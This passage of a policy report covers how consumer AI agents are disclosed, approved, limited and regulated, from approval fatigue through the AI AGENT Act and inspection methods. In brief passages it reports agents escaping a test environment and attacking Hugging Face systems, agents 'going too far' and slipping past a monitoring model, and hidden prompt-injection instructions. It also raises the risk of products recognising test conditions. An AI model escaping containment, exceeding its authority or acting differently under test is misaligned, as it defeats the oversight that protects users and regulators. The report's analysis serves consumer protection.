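This makes "asks before sending" a weaker protection than it sounds for the invented assistant. The approval step guarantees the user a chance to refuse, but whether she uses it well depends on what the approval requests show her and how often she sees them.

### Why some browser warnings worked

Browser warnings show that a message can change real behaviour on a very large scale. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, they continued past a third of Firefox's and 70.2% of Chrome's. This large difference suggested that the design of the warning mattered, although the two browsers also had different users.

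Google then redesigned the Chrome warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt and colleagues (2015) reported that they failed to write a warning people understood well. Yet nearly 30% more of all users chose the safe option, mainly because the new page made that option prominent and the risky one harder to find. A seller that can't explain prompt injection in a sentence could likewise make a suspicious purchase easier to refuse than to approve.

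Reeder and colleagues (2018) later surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had seen a real warning. Their reasons for ignoring the warning varied with the situation, and habit was not the main cause.

Agent prompts have some disadvantages compared with these warnings. A browser interrupts only when it has detected a problem, and the user can usually leave the page with little inconvenience. An agent may ask about every email, most of which are fine, and a user who refuses has to do the work herself. A better equivalent would be a rare, full-screen warning before an unusual action, such as a payment to a shop the agent has never used.

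### Prompts that train people to approve

People who see the same request many times may stop reading it. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which users gradually stop paying close attention.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless, because most of the requests may be harmless. Users given the short description that Hossain and colleagues tested approved about 92% of harmless requests and 55% of unsafe ones. If one request in 100 were unsafe, they would approve 91.3% of all requests. People who refused every unsafe request but treated harmless ones the same way would approve 90.8%. A seller that publishes only its overall approval rate would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether users catch unsafe requests.

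Changes over time are better evidence. Very experienced Claude Code users turn on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, although Anthropic notes that part of the difference may come from people adjusting the product to suit their preferences.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. But 76.6% said they checked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. So fatigue may affect routine requests more than serious ones, if people can tell them apart.

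*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a short setup script can look routine, even though the script could do almost anything. Because the paper covers only reported incidents, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

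Older experiments support the idea that prompts train people to accept or ignore them. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied a consent dialogue for more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users accepted it more often the more it resembled a standard licence agreement. In a three-week field experiment on phones, Vance and colleagues (2018) found that people heeded warnings less over time, but that the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

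An agent that asked about every small purchase could make its user worse at judging the large ones. Meta's executives raised this concern before launching Muse, and the evidence mostly supports it. That evidence is a reason for agents to ask less often and explain more each time. It is a weaker reason to let them decide everything, because people who get few prompts can still refuse the important ones.

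### Warnings as excuses

A seller may behave worse once it has warned its customers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with 147 students. Some estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly. Others, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. When advisers earned more for high estimates and kept this secret, the values they suggested averaged about $20. When they had to disclose it, the average rose to about $24. The estimators allowed for some bias, but not enough, and their estimates got worse.

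The researchers suggested that disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate, since the other person now knew to be careful. Advisers may also have exaggerated because they expected the other person to give their advice less weight. Either explanation could apply to an agent that earns commission from shops. Its seller might disclose the commission and then steer users harder towards the shops that pay.

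Later experiments showed that disclosure can have the opposite effect when advisers can choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that more advisers avoided the conflict when they would have to disclose it, so that they could report having none. An agent's seller can often make the same choice, by refusing commission or by adding an overall spending limit so that it doesn't have to write "there is no limit on the total."

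Disclosure may also make users feel excused from checking a product's work. Someone who adds "sent by my AI assistant" to every email might read the drafts less carefully because the recipients have been warned. Nobody seems to have tested this for personal agents, and the label could instead make her read more carefully, since she may not want to look lazy.

### The argument over mandatory disclosure

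The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think laws requiring disclosure fail so often that legislators should largely give them up. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that people have neither the time nor the background knowledge to use disclosures, and usually don't want to make the decisions the disclosures are supposed to improve. Each new notice competes with all the others for people's attention, though it may look reasonable by itself. Legislators keep requiring more notices because they cost the government little and offend few people, but these notices can take the place of rules that would work better.

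They are also sceptical of simpler notices, because a short summary of a complicated product has to leave something out. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) later tested two simplified formats, including a warning label, on people who were about to answer intimate questions. The formats had little or no effect on how well people understood the privacy terms or how much they revealed.

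This is a serious problem for any proposal to attach a few sentences to every agent. The assistant's 120-word notice is easy to read once, but its user might have five agents and dozens of connected accounts, each with its own notice and updates.

Defenders of disclosure accept much of this evidence but draw a narrower conclusion. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything*, recommend simple, comparable information that arrives when people can use it. Egelman and colleagues (2009) showed online shoppers a privacy rating for each shop and found that the timing of the ratings significantly changed how much extra people would pay for better privacy. For an agent, the best time to show this information is probably just before the user connects an account or switches off an approval step.

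Loewenstein and colleagues also point out that disclosure may affect sellers more than buyers. Food labels are the best example. Shangguan and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 60 studies and found that labelling reduced consumers' energy intake by 6.6%. Manufacturers responded much more strongly on one ingredient, cutting the artificial trans fat in their products by 64.3%, which could benefit even shoppers who never read a label.

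That kind of pressure depends on disclosing a fact that outsiders can measure and compare. Anyone can test food for trans fat, and a reviewer could check whether an agent has an overall spending limit, but a reviewer can't test a statement like "We take your security seriously." Somebody also has to read the disclosure, though it could be a journalist, a consumer group or a competitor.

Better scores don't guarantee that people end up better off. Inspection scores rose after Los Angeles restaurants had to display hygiene grades, but Ho and colleagues (2019) found no clear health benefit from the grades. Jin and Leslie (2003) had reported that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%, and the case became a favourite example of successful disclosure. Using more data, Ho and colleagues found that a salmonella outbreak before the grades came in explained the apparent fall.

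Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against disclosure is stronger for long or late notices than for a requirement to state a few checkable facts, because reviewers and competitors can act on those facts even if most buyers skip the text. Whether such a requirement would reduce harm from agents is still an open question. A company could test this fairly easily by showing some new users the short disclosure before they connect an inbox and others the usual screen, then comparing the two groups' settings, refunds and complaints six months later.

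### Defaults, spending limits and duties of loyalty

A safe default protects a user who reads nothing. If the invented assistant required approval for every purchase by default, it couldn't buy anything alone until she changed the setting. A monthly limit of £100, added to the £50 rule, would be less tiresome. The assistant could then place two £45 orders a month without asking, but it would have to stop before a third.

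Defaults can fail when the seller wants people to change them. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes a US rule that required banks to get a customer's consent before charging certain overdraft fees. Banks made large sums from the fees, so they pressed customers to agree, and many of the most frequent overdrafters consented. The seller of an agent could likewise show "Tired of approving? Turn this off" after every order. Legislators could limit how often sellers make such offers, or set an upper limit that users can't remove with one tap.

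A spending limit also does not protect privacy. The assistant could stay within £100 a month and still reveal a letter from her doctor. Protecting her data would require different defaults, such as letting the assistant read only messages from shops, and these would make the product less useful.

Software could take over some of the checking. Anthropic built a second model to review its programming agent's actions in place of the user. In the company's tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic considers this a big improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully check everything. The test set was small and came from programming, where mistakes differ from a bad purchase.

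Consumer groups have focused more on whose interests an agent serves. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* proposes a "duty of loyalty", under which the provider must operate the agent in the user's best interests. It also suggests using the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that most US states have adopted. Under it, a shop and a customer could agree on a spending limit for her agent as a security procedure. If the shop failed to apply the limit and the agent overspent, she might have the right to reverse the purchase. A limit that exists only in the agent's settings might not be enough, because the shop must have agreed to it.

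A duty of loyalty addresses a problem that spending limits miss. Suppose two shops sell the same ink for £32 and £38, and the more expensive one pays a commission to the company that sells the assistant. A £50 spending limit would allow either purchase. With disclosure alone, the user would have to notice the commission and compare the prices herself. Under a duty of loyalty, the company couldn't have the assistant choose a shop because it pays a commission. The duty would be harder to apply if the more expensive shop also delivered faster, because a court would have to decide which option was best for her. She might also never learn that she had a claim if she couldn't see the assistant's records.

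The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* (Winters, October 2026) calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set each customer's price. It warns that agents get more data, trust and access, and even less responsibility. On that view, even a well-informed user would be at a disadvantage, because she can't see how a shop set her price.

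*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a paper by Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that EU consumer law assumes a human is making the purchase. Legislators designed disclosure rules around the limits of human attention, which agents don't share. An agent could read every word of a shop's terms and stop if it found an unacceptable clause. Busch therefore proposes building information duties, consent and redress into the technical protocols that agents and shops use to deal with each other. This could make disclosure by shops more useful. It helps less with disclosure about the agent itself, since the user would have to rely on the agent to explain its own faults.

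CERRE also wants rules to vary with the product. An agent that needs confirmation at every step should face different duties from one that completes purchases alone, and an agent run by a marketplace raises different concerns from an independent one. This would spare makers of simpler products some unnecessary costs, but regulators would have to judge how much a confirmation protects users who approve nearly everything.

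| Measure | What the user must do | What it would change for the assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short disclosure | Read it and respond | She learns that there is no overall limit | Few people may get through every step |
| Approval by default | Judge each request | No purchase goes through unseen | She may tire of it, or the seller may urge her to switch it off |
| Monthly spending limit | Nothing, if the seller sets it | Mistakes can cost her only so much | It doesn't protect her mail |
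| Duty of loyalty | Nothing at first, but perhaps make a claim later | The seller can't steer her to a dearer shop for commission | A breach is hard to detect and prove |

Sellers could combine these measures at little cost. A spending limit shortens the disclosure, because the seller no longer has to explain that the total is unlimited. The disclosure makes the limit easier to enforce, because a customer who knows that her assistant must stop at £100 can complain when it spends £140. However good the defaults are, she still needs to be informed to make some decisions that only she can make, such as whether finding old receipts is worth letting a company's software read letters from her doctor.

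## What regulators should be told and how it can be checked

A spending limit protects the user of the invented inbox-and-shopping assistant only if it works as the seller describes. She can check her own account, but she can't discover that the limit failed for one customer in 10,000. A regulator could, if it received the right information and had a way to check it. The United States, the UK and the EU don't yet require companies to file that information for an ordinary personal agent. The closest examples are a pending US bill, some voluntary arrangements, and the rules for cars and high-risk AI.

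### What an authority needs beyond the buyer's summary

An authority needs several kinds of information that the seller's 120-word disclosure leaves out.

| Subject | What the buyer learns | What the authority needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and defaults | It buys items under £50 without asking | Every action it can take, the default for each, the share of users on each setting, and whether software enforces the approval steps |
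| Tests | Hidden instructions could redirect it | The number of runs and failures, the version tested, and the attacks that still succeed |
| Changes | A new sentence when her settings change | A dated list of changes to the model, tools and defaults |
| Logs | Her own activity | Comparable records from many accounts, without the text of people's messages |
| Complaints | How to make one | Counts by type, the outcomes, and the number of tasks the assistant attempted |
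| Incidents | What happened to her | A prompt account of each serious failure, its cause and how many people it affected |

Regulators should be told the share of users on each setting, which is easy to overlook. If the assistant needs approval for every email by default but 70% of users have switched that off, the default describes only 30% of accounts.

To interpret the number of complaints about an assistant, regulators need to know how many tasks it has carried out. Five hundred complaints about wrong orders would be one in 10,000 if the assistant had placed 5 million orders, but one in 100 if it had placed 50,000. Users also can't complain about harm they don't notice, such as an assistant continuing to read an inbox after its user has disconnected it, so the seller should also report the failures that its own staff and software find.

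### When the authority gets the information

A law might require a company to notify an authority before launch, register its product, send regular reports, or hand over records when asked. The choice matters a great deal in cases like the overnight update that turned the assistant's suggestions into purchases.

A notice before launch would have described a product that only made suggestions. So would an entry in a register, unless the seller had to update it. A monthly report would have revealed the change, but up to a month late. The authority could have worked out exactly what happened if it had the power to demand records, but only if something had prompted it to ask and the seller had kept the logs.

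Notice before launch is the only one of these that can prevent the first harm. But it has to rely on tests, because nobody has used the product yet, and a waiting period would delay harmless products along with dangerous ones. Registration costs little and can be revoked if a seller misbehaves, but an entry may contain only a name and a promise. For the assistant, a reasonable combination would be a short notice before launch, another before any update that lets it do more without approval, and a duty to keep logs in case the authority asks for them.

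### What the AI AGENT Act would cover

The most developed American proposal relies mainly on registration. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The official record lists no cosponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it seems to have stayed. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

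Senator Warner's bill is about access to platforms. Its official purpose is "to promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs", and it would stop the largest online services from shutting out other companies' agents. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Warner's office, presents the bill as a way for start-ups to compete with the biggest technology companies. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) similarly argues that although agentic AI could let platforms control what people do, truly independent agents could be a counterweight. The bill contains much less about what a company must tell the person who buys an agent.

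According to the law firm DWT (2026), the introduced bill is 25 pages long, like the June draft, and keeps its main parts. It would let users delegate their access to an agent, require large platforms to admit the agent, impose certain duties on the agent toward its user, and have the FTC keep a register. DWT also mentions three technical bodies whose work might inform the standards. The June draft named none, so this may be a change. Committees often rewrite bills, so the draft's details are best read as a sign of what Warner wants.

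The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers software that has a user's express, limited and revocable authorisation to deal with a large platform for her. A platform, which could be a shop, a social network, a financial service or an AI service, counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The invented assistant would need to register before it used the official interface of a large email service or marketplace. If it bought ink only from small shops, those purchases would fall outside the scheme.

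The draft bill might also not cover an agent that operates the user's own browser. DWT points out that the bill doesn't address agents that visit a platform "as" the user, and instead expects agents to connect through a separate interface. That is a large gap, because browser agents had some of the highest autonomy grades in the AI Agent Index. But the bill's definition of a provider is surprisingly broad. It includes people who run an agent only for themselves, so a hobbyist might have to register with the FTC before her home-made assistant could use a marketplace's interface.

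### Registration and outside certification

Under the June draft, the FTC could let companies register by self-attestation, meaning that they declare their own compliance. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't clearly state whether the agent can operate before the evaluation is complete. If it can, the assistant could handle mail and money for nearly six months with only its seller's declaration that it complies.

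The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office describes registration as a defence against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. Its example is "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app through which Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data. A register would help a platform turn away an unknown app, but it would be less help against a well-known company that registers honestly and then changes its defaults.

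The certification bodies would publish standards and periodically assess agents against them. A certified agent would be presumed to comply unless someone alleging a breach rebutted that presumption with evidence. This would give sellers a good reason to pay for an outside check. The draft bars any body that one company owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one company. But a body could still earn a third of its revenue from each of three large sellers, which would make it reluctant to upset any of them.

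### Records and duties that consent can't waive

The agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. But the draft refers to "actions taken on the user's behalf", and a seller could argue that opening a letter from the user's doctor is not one. The agent would not have to produce records the user had told it to delete, which protects her privacy but could also remove evidence of a fault.

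The draft gives the user a right to these records but doesn't require the company to send them to the FTC. The FTC would have to obtain them through its ordinary investigative powers, and it would learn more from other people.

| Information | Who would receive it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company's registration | The FTC | Defaults, test results and later changes, unless the FTC asked for them |
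| Records of the agent's actions | The user, on request | Perhaps what the agent read, and anything she had deleted |
| A platform's reasons for refusing an agent on privacy or security grounds | The FTC, and the public once sensitive details are out | Problems with agents that platforms admit |
| Complaints from users, platforms and agent companies | The FTC | Harm that nobody notices |

The platforms' reports are the most unusual part. A marketplace can see what thousands of copies of an agent do on its site without relying on the agent's seller for that information. But the marketplace may also run a rival agent and want to report the seller unfairly. The draft therefore lets the seller appeal to the FTC and gives it 14 days to fix the problem, though the 14 was in square brackets, which usually means that the drafters had not settled the number.

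Beyond disclosure, the agent must not harm its user in reasonably foreseeable ways, benefit itself at her expense, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Its company can't sell her data or use it for advertising or profiling, and the agent can't pass its authority to another company's agent unless she has specifically agreed.

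No contract, terms of service or consent can waive these duties. The user could still authorise the assistant to buy items under £50, because her directions define its job, but she could not waive the duty to do that job carefully. A court or the FTC would also have to ignore any term that conflicts with the duties when judging her reasonable expectations, so clause 14 of the invented terms would be of little use to the seller.

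A reasonable objection is that someone on a low income might gladly let a company use her shopping history in exchange for a free agent, and the bill would forbid this however well she understood the bargain. DWT expects the duties to strain businesses that depend on advertising and push them towards subscriptions. But evidence that people rarely read terms suggests that most would never have considered the bargain.

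The draft's wording on self-dealing may need work. It prohibits conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", but if the assistant picks the £38 ink over the £32 ink for a commission, the money goes to the company that sells the assistant. Warner's office says affiliate links would be allowed as long as the agent doesn't put its own interests ahead of the consumer's, so the intention is clear enough. The draft also holds the company responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents, which could lead to disputes over how many wrong orders make a pattern.

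Fines could be very large because each affected user would count as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule was about $53,000 per violation in 2025, so the seller of an assistant that overspent on 1,000 accounts could in theory be fined about $53 million. But the bill doesn't specify who bears the customers' losses. DWT gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected.

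### How regulators get information now

The UK's regulators have no special right to advance notice of a new agent, and they have complained that companies do not always engage with them early or openly. On 16 November 2026, two weeks after their joint statement on personal agents, the four members of the DRCF wrote to the Chancellor, two Secretaries of State and the Minister for AI about their joint work and what they expect of companies that bring agents to market. They wrote that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). They said that some firms had engaged early and constructively, and that all firms should talk to regulators before launch.

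A letter to ministers can't oblige a company to do anything, but it signals that staying silent is risky, since a regulator that learns about a product from the news may start out more suspicious. Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, welcomes the letter but criticises the government for not publishing its own position on agents that use public services. An agent that fills in a benefits claim could do far more damage than one that orders ink, and the person it harms may not count as a consumer.

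Meta launched Muse in the UK eight days after the letter. The ICO, the data protection regulator, announced in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The scheme is meant to let the ICO scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. This is close to the continuing reporting a regulator needs, and Meta agreed to it without a new law.

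The statement gives no timetable, list of measurements or promise of publication. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the ICO will learn how many users switch off approval, or hear about updates before they happen. A voluntary scheme also covers only the companies that volunteer. If Muse's competitors don't report, the ICO may know most about the most cooperative company, and Meta may reasonably resent that.

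The scheme works alongside compulsory powers. The ICO can demand information from a company and inspect how it handles data, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a power to make a company commission a report from an approved expert. Two older duties partly overlap with the scheme. A company that finds a high risk to people's data, and can't reduce it, must consult the ICO before it starts processing. A company must also normally report a personal data breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If a hidden instruction made the assistant send out a letter from its user's doctor, the seller would probably have to report that. The 72-hour rule wouldn't apply if the assistant bought a dozen unwanted cartridges, because no data would have leaked.

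American regulators also rely on existing powers. The FTC's chair, who brought up audit trails for agents in September, sees no need yet for new laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, how they tested and monitored companion chatbots. It could send similar questions to companies that sell personal agents.

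Existing law is enough to obtain records that a company has, but it is weaker where the company never created them. An audit trail has to record who approved an action, under which settings and on which version of the product. If the software didn't save those facts, nobody can reconstruct them a year later. The new rule with the strongest case is therefore a minimum standard for logs.

### What EU law leaves out

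The EU's AI Act has detailed documentation rules for "high-risk" systems. A provider must prepare a technical file on the system's purpose, design, tests and human oversight, and keep the file for ten years. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also register most such systems in an EU database, much of which the public can search, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for a death. A substantial modification can require a new assessment. These duties would give an authority answers to nearly every question in the table of what it needs, but most of the duties won't apply before December 2027.

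Most personal agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, education, credit scoring, and pricing for life and health insurance. An agent that sorts mail, arranges travel or buys household goods is not covered, even if it can spend thousands of pounds without asking. The same software could become high-risk if its seller marketed it to employers for screening job applications. The classification depends on the system's purpose and hardly at all on its autonomy.

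Some systems that work in a listed area can be exempt because they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. The Act as adopted in 2024 still requires their providers to document that judgment and register, so the authorities can find companies that have exempted themselves. The invented assistant was never on the list, so it doesn't need the exemption and its seller has nothing to register.

The Act does require the developer of the general-purpose model inside an agent to give the EU's AI Office technical documentation on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. This is useful if the model is easy to hijack. But the £50 rule is in the software around the model, so the model's documentation wouldn't cover it. If the seller raised the threshold to £5,000, the model's developer might not know.

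### What crash reports show about incident reporting

American road safety rules come closer to what agents need, because they cover what happens in use and apply to driver assistance as well as full automation. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies at first had one day to report the most serious crashes. Since June 2025 they have had five days, and they no longer have to report some minor crashes.

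The 30-second rule avoids an argument about blame. A company can't leave a crash out because it thinks the driver was at fault, or because the system switched itself off a moment before impact. A rule for agents could work the same way. The seller would report any loss above a certain amount if its agent had accessed the account shortly before, and would leave the cause to the investigation.

Following the rule is much easier than using the figures published under it. The first release, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes with Level 2 systems over about ten months, and 273 of them involved Teslas. NHTSA warned people not to rank carmakers by these numbers. The data didn't include how many miles each company's cars had driven with assistance on. Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, while other makers may hear of a crash only when a customer complains, so a company with better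 records can look more dangerous. Rules for agents would need to require the same minimum logs from everyone, and a count of completed tasks as well as failures.

Somebody also has to check the reports that companies are required to file. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

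Senator Warner takes a different approach to AI incidents in another bill, the Secure AI Development Act. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), published by his office, describes a voluntary reporting system modelled on aviation's. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't punish them, and they often gain some protection from penalties. This produces candid reports about near misses. Such a system is less suited to a seller whose agent has just overspent on a thousand cards, because the regulator would need to identify the seller.

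Outsiders can learn a lot from good records. DWT describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's follow-up found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. These agents were not consumer products, but producing such figures for any group of agents requires a record of what each one did.

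### How often self-declared labels are wrong

A law requiring every seller to declare its agent's autonomy level, defaults and access would resemble the privacy labels in app stores. Apple has shown these labels since December 2020 and Google since 2022. App developers fill them in themselves, and several groups of researchers have checked whether they are true.

| Audit | How the researchers checked | Apps checked | Result |
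|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues (2022), *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* | Opened each app, left it alone and recorded the data it sent | 1,687 on iPhones | At least 16% sent data that the label didn't declare |
| Kollnig and colleagues (2022), *Goodbye Tracking?* | Recorded which internet addresses each app contacted when first opened | iPhone apps labelled as collecting no data | 69% contacted a known tracking company |
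| Xiao and colleagues (2023), *Lalaine* | Ran each app and compared the data it sent, and the purpose, with the label | 5,102 on iPhones | About two-thirds had a mismatch |
| Mozilla (2023), *See No Evil* | Compared each label with the app's own privacy policy | 40 popular apps on Google Play | Nearly 80% had a discrepancy |

The results range from 16% to nearly 80%, mainly because the researchers looked for different things. Koch and colleagues never touched the apps after opening them, so they could only find data that an app sent immediately, which makes their figure a minimum. Mozilla compared one company document with another and didn't observe the apps. An app that contacts a tracking company may still have an accurate label, since Apple's definition of "collecting" data has exceptions. No single figure is the true error rate, but all four audits found far too many mistakes for a regulator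 to accept a label without checking it.

Not all of these developers were lying, since many apps include code from advertising and analytics companies, and a developer may not know what that code sends. The seller of an agent has the same difficulty if it rents its model from another company. It may honestly declare that the agent always asks before accepting a shop's terms, and then find that a new version of the model asks less reliably.

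Regulators can verify the claim that an agent "never sends email without your approval" by checking the software that blocks sending. An autonomy level is harder to verify because the grader has to interpret a scale. A regulator that wants reliable labels would do better to require the facts and work out the level itself.

### Test accounts, log samples and repeat tests

The simplest check is to use the product as a customer would. An inspector could open an account under an invented name, fill its inbox with made-up mail and attach a real card with a low balance. She could then ask the assistant for an item at £49.99 and another at £50. It should buy the first without asking and request approval for the second. She could also order two £30 cartridges together, to see whether the limit applies to the item or the basket, and send the account an email with a hidden instruction.

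Because a language model may respond differently each time, she would have to repeat the tests. If the assistant behaved properly in all of 20 runs, she could rule out only a failure rate above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take around 300 runs without a failure. Software could do most of this work, but a test with real purchases would soon become expensive.

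The seller mustn't know which accounts are tests. Nate allegedly kept a list of investors so that its staff could rush their orders. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only then. An inspector should therefore use ordinary phones, addresses and payment cards, and compare the results with logs from real customers.

Logs reveal rare failures that test accounts would miss. For the approval step, the authority could use a program to check every email the assistant sent in a month and list any without a recorded approval. It would need to sample only for questions that require human judgment, such as whether the user wanted the cartridge she got. If reviewers found no wrong purchases in a random sample of 3,000, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000.

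That holds only if the log is complete. The authority can test this by comparing the log with records the seller doesn't control. If a payment company had processed 10,000 purchases by the assistant and the log contained 9,940, somebody would have to explain the other 60. An email provider's record of sent messages could be used the same way. Reading is harder to verify because it leaves fewer traces outside the seller's system, though email and calendar services usually record when a connected app requests data.

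Inspectors can do most of this without exposing anyone's messages. To check the £50 rule, an inspector needs the time, the amount, the settings and the approval, but not the email that led to the purchase. She might need the full text of a few messages suspected of containing prompt injections. Those messages may include a friend's account of an illness, so the authority should ask for as few as it can and delete them afterwards.

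All these results go out of date when the product changes, just as an autonomy certificate would need renewal when an agent's tools changed. It makes sense to repeat the full set of tests when the seller adds a tool, changes a default, raises a limit or replaces the model, and to run a small random selection in between. Re-running every test after every update would be wasteful for a product that changes weekly. The seller would have to attach a version number to each log entry, so that an inspector could tell whether failures began with a particular update.

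### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Journalists, researchers and competitors could find errors that a busy regulator would miss, but only in information they can see. The product's permitted actions, default settings, spending limits and change history should therefore be public. Customers can discover most of these by using the product, so the seller has little justification for keeping them secret. Failure and complaint rates should also be public, along with the number of tasks the product performed.

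Companies will resist some of this, as Nate allegedly did by calling its automation rate a trade secret. In NHTSA's crash data, Tesla has withheld its descriptions of crashes and the software versions involved as confidential business information. An agent's source code and the details of how the company trains its model are legitimate secrets, but how often the agent buys the wrong thing is not. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would publish platforms' reports after removing "business sensitive data", and much would depend on whether the FTC or the company decided what that covers.

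Security is a better reason for delay. If a regulator published a working prompt injection, thieves could copy it the same day. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix an ordinary software flaw before they publish the details. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so some attacks may have to stay confidential for longer. The regulator could still publish how many of its attacks succeeded, which would help buyers without helping thieves much.

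Small companies would pay the most per user. If preparing the filing cost £20,000, a seller with 1,000 users would pay £20 for each user, and a seller with a million would pay 2p. Heavy requirements could leave the market to Meta and OpenAI, which Warner's bill is supposed to prevent. But a small seller's agent can empty a bank account or leak a medical letter just as a large seller's can, and a company with three employees may have done less testing.

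Regulators could require the same basic safeguards of every seller and more paperwork from larger ones. Every seller whose agent can send, buy or delete without approval would file a one-page list of actions and defaults, keep standard logs and report serious incidents. Only sellers above a certain number of users would have to pay for outside tests and send regular statistics. A regulator could also publish free test scenarios and a standard log format, which would save small firms the cost of hiring a consultant to create them. The threshold should depend on the agent's authority as well as its number of users, since an agent that manages the savings of 500 people may deserve more attention than one that orders ink for 50,000.
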